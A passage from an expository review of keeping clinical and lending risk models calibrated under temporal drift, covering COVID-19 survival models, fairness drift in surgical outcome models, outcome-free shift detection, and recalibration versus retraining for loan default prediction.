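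### Survival models during the COVID-19 pandemic

The pandemic changed patients' risks much faster than improvements in heart surgery had. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, used the records of 34,912 COVID-19 patients from 12 hospitals in and around New York. They trained models on patients admitted by 23 April 2020 to predict 28-day survival, then simulated their use over the next two years. Hospital staff had used an earlier version of one model, NOCOS, but nobody used the study's updated predictions.

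The system checks the latest 2,000 patients each time another 500 arrive. It measures miscalibration with the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average gap between predicted and observed risk. If the ICI is above 0.03, the system updates the model on those 2,000 patients. New patients get the updated predictions only after a further 28 days, because the hospital could not have known the outcomes sooner.

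The table compares updates for NOCOS (a custom linear model), logistic regression and XGBoost. Each cell gives the ICI, where lower is better, followed by the AUC.

| Update | NOCOS | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 / 0.758 | 0.116 / 0.759 | 0.109 / 0.762 |
| Intercept | 0.021 / 0.753 | 0.017 / 0.754 | 0.015 / 0.759 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 / 0.755 | 0.015 / 0.756 | 0.016 / 0.759 |
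| Re-estimated, same variables | 0.014 / 0.749 | 0.018 / 0.756 | 0.015 / 0.749 |
| Re-estimated, new choice of variables | 0.019 / 0.758 | 0.016 / 0.746 | 0.017 / 0.736 |

Changing one number removed most of the miscalibration. Mortality had fallen from 23% among the early patients to 11% among the later ones, a 12-point drop about the size of the original error. The models still ranked patients by risk nearly as well as before, but they kept predicting the death rates of spring 2020. Larger updates improved calibration little further, and choosing new variables lowered XGBoost's AUC by 0.026.

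Poor calibration can make a model harmful even if it ranks patients well. Levy and colleagues measured this by net benefit, which is the number of correct warnings minus a penalty for each false alarm. If staff act on any risk above 20%, each false alarm cancels a quarter of a correct warning. A model that correctly flags 60 patients who would die and wrongly flags 320 who would survive then scores 60 − 80 = −20, which is worse than the zero for flagging nobody. The models' net benefit was negative over a wide range of thresholds without updates and mostly positive with them.

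The comparison is probably a little too favourable to updating, because Levy and colleagues chose the window size and the threshold by running part of the same replay, up to November 2021. They did avoid the more common mistake of assuming that outcomes are known at once. When they repeated the replay with that assumption, the results were too optimistic.

### What happens to fairness between groups

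The updated COVID-19 models performed similarly for men and women and across racial groups. Results were less consistent in a much longer replay reported in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which covered 1.74 million operations on US veterans. The team trained random forests on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then followed the models from 2014 to 2023.

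A drift detector monitored calibration in the whole population and raised an alarm only when calibration got worse. A second procedure then selected between keeping the model and three kinds of recalibration, favoring small changes. Over the ten years, the system updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The updates kept calibration stable, but accuracy recovered fully only for the readmission model. That model also ended up detecting a smaller share of readmissions than at the start.

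The researchers call changes over time in the gap between groups "fairness drift." Without updates, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened for all three outcomes. Updates brought the gap back almost to its original size for readmission and slowed its growth for mortality, but had no statistically detectable effect on it for pneumonia. The pneumonia model also lost more accuracy for Black patients than for White patients. Updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened.

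Updating a model can improve its calibration for every group and still leave a wider gap between groups. The original pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women and got worse for men, which narrowed the gap between them. Updates improved calibration for both sexes, but more for men, and the gap was then larger than it would have been without them. A hospital that monitored only the gap would have preferred the original model, even though its calibration was worse for both sexes.

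Men had 91% of the operations, so their data largely determined when the detector raised an alarm and what the update corrected. Monitoring women separately would be difficult because even this national dataset has fewer than 40 deaths of women per quarter. Racial groups other than Black and White were too small to analyse. Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory and did not correct for the many comparisons they made, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single gap.

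### Detecting harmful shifts before outcomes arrive

The COVID-19 and surgery systems both respond only after outcomes are known. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested an alarm that doesn't need outcomes, by replaying records from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death in hospital within two weeks, and the alarm applied a two-sample test to the model's outputs.

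It detected some changes that a hospital might overlook. When one hospital changed how many BNP and D-dimer blood tests it carried out, the model's performance changed in several groups of patients. After the BNP change, the AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. A switch to a more sensitive troponin test produced no detectable shift. The researchers also found no shift when they tested the whole pandemic period at once, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they tested 14-day windows.

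Models from academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but not the other way round. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the average AUC by 0.04 for both types of hospital.

Subasri and colleagues also report that updating the model after an alarm significantly improved its performance during the pandemic. Unlike the alarm, the update requires labels. In this case the labels arrived within two weeks, much faster than in many other uses.

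### Recalibrating or retraining a lending model

In lending, recalibration was not enough. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, replayed 1.35 million loans, 20% of which ended in default. They trained an XGBoost model on loans from before 2010 and compared four policies from 2010 to 2018. The first never changes the model. The second and third update it every year, the second by recalibrating it on the previous year's loans and the third by retraining it on the previous three years' loans. The fourth acts only when the inputs have changed enough, and recalibrates or retrains depending on the size of the change and how well the model performs.

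They measured stability by volatility, the average absolute yearly change in AUC plus the average absolute yearly change in calibration error. They assumed that each recalibration costs one unit and each retraining costs five.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
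| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered updates | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Recalibration improved the probabilities but could not improve the ranking, while retraining improved both. This is consistent with a change in the relation between borrowers' characteristics and default, like the changes in p(y|x) that researchers have measured in other tabular data. But the original model was trained on only two and a half years of early loans, so a larger training set may explain part of the gain from retraining.

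Yearly recalibration had the highest volatility. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that this is because a flexible correction follows the noise in each year's data. But the data average more than 100,000 loans a year, which should limit the noise, so delay seems at least as likely a cause. Each correction fits the previous year's default rate and is wrong whenever the rate changes direction.

The paper's main claim is that triggered updates are more stable than yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost. The evidence for this is weak. The difference in volatility is 0.002, and the 95% intervals overlap almost completely (0.026 to 0.069 and 0.028 to 0.066). The researchers also chose the triggers using the same nine years they report results for. The reported cost of 12 doesn't match the listed actions, since one retraining and two recalibrations add up to 7. The other five units may be the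 initial training, which isn't counted for the other policies.

Low volatility is also a questionable goal, because a model that improves sharply counts as unstable, while one that is equally bad every year gets a perfect score. When the researchers counted only changes for the worse, yearly retraining was the most stable policy. A lender that cares mainly about identifying risky borrowers would probably still choose yearly retraining unless it is very expensive.

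### Late, missing and altered outcomes

The lending replay treats defaults on each year's loans as known by the end of that year. But a loan made in December can default long afterwards, so a lender that retrains in January has incomplete labels for its newest loans. If it counts those loans as repaid, the updated model will underestimate risk.

Small hospitals may collect data too slowly to keep a model up to date. The 12 New York hospitals together admitted about 1,100 COVID-19 patients a month after April 2020. At that rate, an average hospital among them would have needed nearly two years to collect 2,000 patients on its own, and several variants came and went in that time. Davis and colleagues (2022) suggest that hospitals could pool their data for monitoring and updating. They also note that licences for commercial models may forbid local updates, in which case a hospital can do little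 but wait for the vendor or switch the model off. Early in the pandemic, a sepsis model in use produced 43% more alerts, and staff disabled it for a time.

The lending data contain only loans that a lender granted, so they have no labels for whether refused applicants would have repaid. A model that helps decide who gets a loan also affects which cases are available for its next update.

A model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 40% risk of death, and staff give extra treatment to anyone above 30%. The treatment halves the risk, so 20 die. The records now show 40 predicted deaths and 20 actual ones, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk, even though 40% was correct for patients without the extra treatment. Recalibration would lower the predicted risk for similar patients to 20%, which is below the threshold for treatment. If staff then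 stopped giving them the extra treatment, 40 of the next 100 would die instead of 20.

Reynard and colleagues warn of this effect. Davis and colleagues (2022) do too, and they say that developers still need updating methods that can cope with it. The effect may also be present in the New York records, because doctors there used NOCOS extensively when assessing patients and planning their care.

Records of models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center show how hard it is to interpret a change. For the 2022 paper, Davis and colleagues examined the stored predictions of two models there. One, LACE+, predicts readmission and serves as a benchmark for quality. In the last year of the records, readmissions may have been trending below its predictions. This could mean better care or worse calibration, or that more patients had gone to other hospitals, whose records the researchers did not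 have. Recalibrating the model to the hospital's own results every year would erase any improvement that the benchmark was supposed to reveal.

The other model, VSAIL, predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. In its first year, about one in 19 flagged patients went on to have either. In February 2021 the rate fell to one in 136 because the hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader group of patients. In the original group, the rate was still one in 22. An automatic system that responded to the overall rate might have retrained a model that still worked for the patients it was built for.

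### What the records can prove about an update

A replay can show that an updated model would have predicted the recorded outcomes better than the old one. Both versions are tested on the same patients, so the comparison is fair if the researchers chose the settings beforehand and used only outcomes available at the time. The New York study comes close to meeting these conditions, and its improvement in calibration is far too large to have come from tuning.

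A replay cannot establish that the update would have saved lives, because nobody acted on the new predictions. A calculation of net benefit assumes that staff would follow the model whenever a risk exceeds the threshold. If the old model influenced treatment, the recorded outcomes also depend on its advice, and patients might have fared differently with the new one.

Live records include what staff did, but they are usually used to compare one period with another. If deaths fall after an update in March, the cause might be the update, a new drug or the end of winter. To separate these causes, a hospital could randomly assign patients or wards to the old and new versions during the same months. Reynard and colleagues cite a pilot trial of this kind for a precursor of T-MACS, in which significantly more patients went home safely within four hours than under standard care. That trial tested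 whether to use a model at all, but the same design could test an update.
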